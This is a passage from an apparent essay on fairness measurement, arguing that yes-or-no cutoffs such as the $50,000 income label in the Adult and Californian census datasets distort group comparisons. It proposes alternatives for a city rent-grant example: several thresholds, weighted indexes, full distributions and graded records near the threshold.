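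"Retiring Adult" found that $50,000 was an unusually high cutoff, since the median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 76 per cent of people earned less than $50,000, as did 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women. A model that predicted "below" for everyone would therefore have been right more often about Black people and women than about the population as a whole. An ordinary model trained on the data was 85 per cent accurate overall, 91.4 per cent for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women. A researcher comparing only these accuracy figures might have thought that the model served the disadvantaged groups best.

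Ding and colleagues then moved the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained new models at each step. The models' accuracy and the gaps between groups both changed considerably. Requiring a model to label equal proportions of each group as high earners reduced its accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Papers that tested a fairness method only at $50,000 could have understated how much the method reduces accuracy.

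Ding and colleagues drew their replacement data from a larger and more recent survey. They kept $50,000 as the standard cutoff so that researchers could replace the old data with the new, but they also offered other cutoffs. The $50,000 cutoff now divides the population differently. In the 2018 sample of Californian workers that *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses, 41.1 per cent earn more than that. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also keeps the $50,000 label, and adds one for whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, roughly the median, which records a 21-minute commute and a two-hour commute as the same outcome.

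The share of people with incomes above $50,000 may be useful for comparing prediction methods, but it doesn't measure sufficiency, because nobody proposed $50,000 as the income at which a person has enough.

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, also moved the cutoff, setting it at each tenth of the income distribution. Gaps between groups in the models' predictions were largest with cutoffs in the middle. They sensibly advise researchers to test several cutoffs, but their advice to avoid splitting at the median because it tends to produce the largest gaps is odd. The two bell curves also have their largest gap in the middle, although the groups don't change from one row of the table to the next. Choosing a cutoff nearer either end of the scale would make a model look fairer without changing how it treats anyone.

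The same problem arises when researchers merge three or more outcome categories into two. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, sorted the people in the Adult data into three classes: low income with little education, low income with more education, and high income. The shares of men and women whom their model placed in these classes differed by 5, 32 and 27 percentage points, respectively. An auditor who compared only the first class with everyone else would have found a 5-point gap and might well have missed the larger ones.

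Across all their tests, merging classes understated disparities by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and occasionally overstated them by up to 0.16. Part of the difference arises because their own measure reports the largest gap in any class. Even so, the auditor in the example would have missed most of the difference between men and women.

*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with reported income. After trimming the extremes, it finds average incomes of $70,039 for white Californians and $50,985 for Black Californians. The software that supplies the data renumbers people when it prepares the labels, so a first attempt to recover the incomes matched them to the wrong people. The mistake was noticed only because income seemed unrelated to education or hours worked.

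### Granted or refused, enough or not enough

The city's decision to give an applicant a rent grant is easy to confuse with the outcome, whether the applicant has enough, because both are easy to record as yes or no. Of the city's 1,000 applicants, 30 received grants and still fell short, and 680 had enough without one. Anyone who assumed that applicants had enough if they received a grant and fell short if they didn't would be wrong about 710 of them.

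Many common fairness measures compare decisions, but Hertweck and colleagues compare the consequences of decisions, because equal approval rates can lead to very unequal results. Suppose two districts have 100 applicants each. Without help, everyone in the first has 8 units and everyone in the second has 6. The city has 300 units to give away, and the threshold is 10.

| | Grants in each district | Size of grant | First district with enough | Second district with enough |
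|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grant for everyone | 50 | 3 units | 50% | 0% |
| Grant fitted to the shortfall | 50 | 2 or 4 units | 50% | 50% |

Both plans approve half of the applicants in each district and cost the same. The first plan leaves every recipient in the second district at 9, one unit below the threshold, while recipients in the first district have 11. A record of who received a grant would be the same under both plans.

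*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) studied the likely effects of using predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets help from job programmes. Requiring the predictions to satisfy statistical parity between men and women undermined efforts to close the gender gap in long-term unemployment and to reduce long-term unemployment overall. It was better to predict how each person would fare with and without the help, because a person's risk alone does not show whether the help would reduce it.

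An agency often has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a family gets a flat, but that is no reason to record the result as yes or no. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, similarly distinguishes treatment decisions, for which doctors may need a cutoff, from the analysis of how patients fared, for which researchers don't need one.

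### Recording more than a yes or no

The smallest change is to report the share above several thresholds. Altman and Royston note that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. If a city published the shares with at least 4, 7, 10 and 13 units, readers could also see whether a gap between districts depended on the cutoff. The city should choose these levels before it sees the results. Altman and Royston warn that researchers who try many cutoffs and keep the most convincing one are likely to find effects that do not exist, and a council could similarly choose the cutoffs that make its results look best.

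Several figures are harder to act on than one, so some American states combine them into an index. C-SAIL, an education research centre, gives an example with five bands. An advanced pupil scores 1.1, a proficient one 1, and pupils in the three lower bands 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Lifting a pupil out of the lowest band adds 0.3, as much as lifting one across the line into proficiency. More than 100 researchers, policymakers and educators backed a letter asking for such alternatives, and federal rules came to allow indexes, though not average test scores, as a school's main measure. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis would want an advanced pupil to score 1, the same as a proficient one.

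Publishing the whole distribution avoids choosing weights. For every possible threshold, the city would show the share of people below it. Ho argued for looking at test scores in this way, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) compares groups' entire distributions of predicted income instead of their shares above one cutoff. Two scoring rules for the rent grants might give these results:

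| Share of applicants below | 4 units | 6 units | 8 units | 10 units | 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| New rule | 4% | 6% | 8% | 9% | 15% |

The new rule is better at a threshold of 10 or 12, and the old rule is better at 8 or below. Councillors can now see which disagreements about the threshold affect their choice of rule. Those who favour 10 and those who favour 12, for example, will choose the same one. If one rule had a smaller share below every level, the whole council could prefer it without agreeing on a threshold.

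However, a full distribution is much harder to explain than "90 per cent have enough", and a council cannot write a simple target for it. Summaries without a cutoff are simpler, but they may not measure whether people have enough. For example, with the two bell curves, a random member of the first group has about a 64 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random member of the second. That figure would be the same whether everyone in both groups was a millionaire or everyone was starving.

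A third remedy is to let the record change gradually near the threshold. A person with 9 units or less could count as 0, a person with 11 or more as 1, and people in between in proportion, so that 9.5 counts as a quarter and 10.5 as three quarters. A small error then makes only a small difference to anyone's record. With the survey errors described above, the graded share would be about 81.4 per cent when the correct figure is 82.5, an error of about one point instead of three. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) also suggests smoothing the cutoff, because small errors near a sharp cutoff can change decisions, which makes it hard to tell how precise an estimate of the gap between groups is.

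The city would have to say whether the grades represent doubt about a person's true level or the vagueness of "enough" itself. As the survey improves, the band between 9 and 11 should shrink if the grades represent doubt, but not if they represent vagueness.

Under either reading, the share would no longer be a count of people, so a figure of 82.5 per cent would not mean that 825 applicants have enough. A tenant with 9.5 units would learn little from being told that she counts as a quarter. The city could keep most of the simplicity by publishing the ordinary count with a warning beside it. In the survey above, it would report that about 82 per cent of applicants seem to have enough, and that about 20 per cent have a recorded level within one unit of the threshold.
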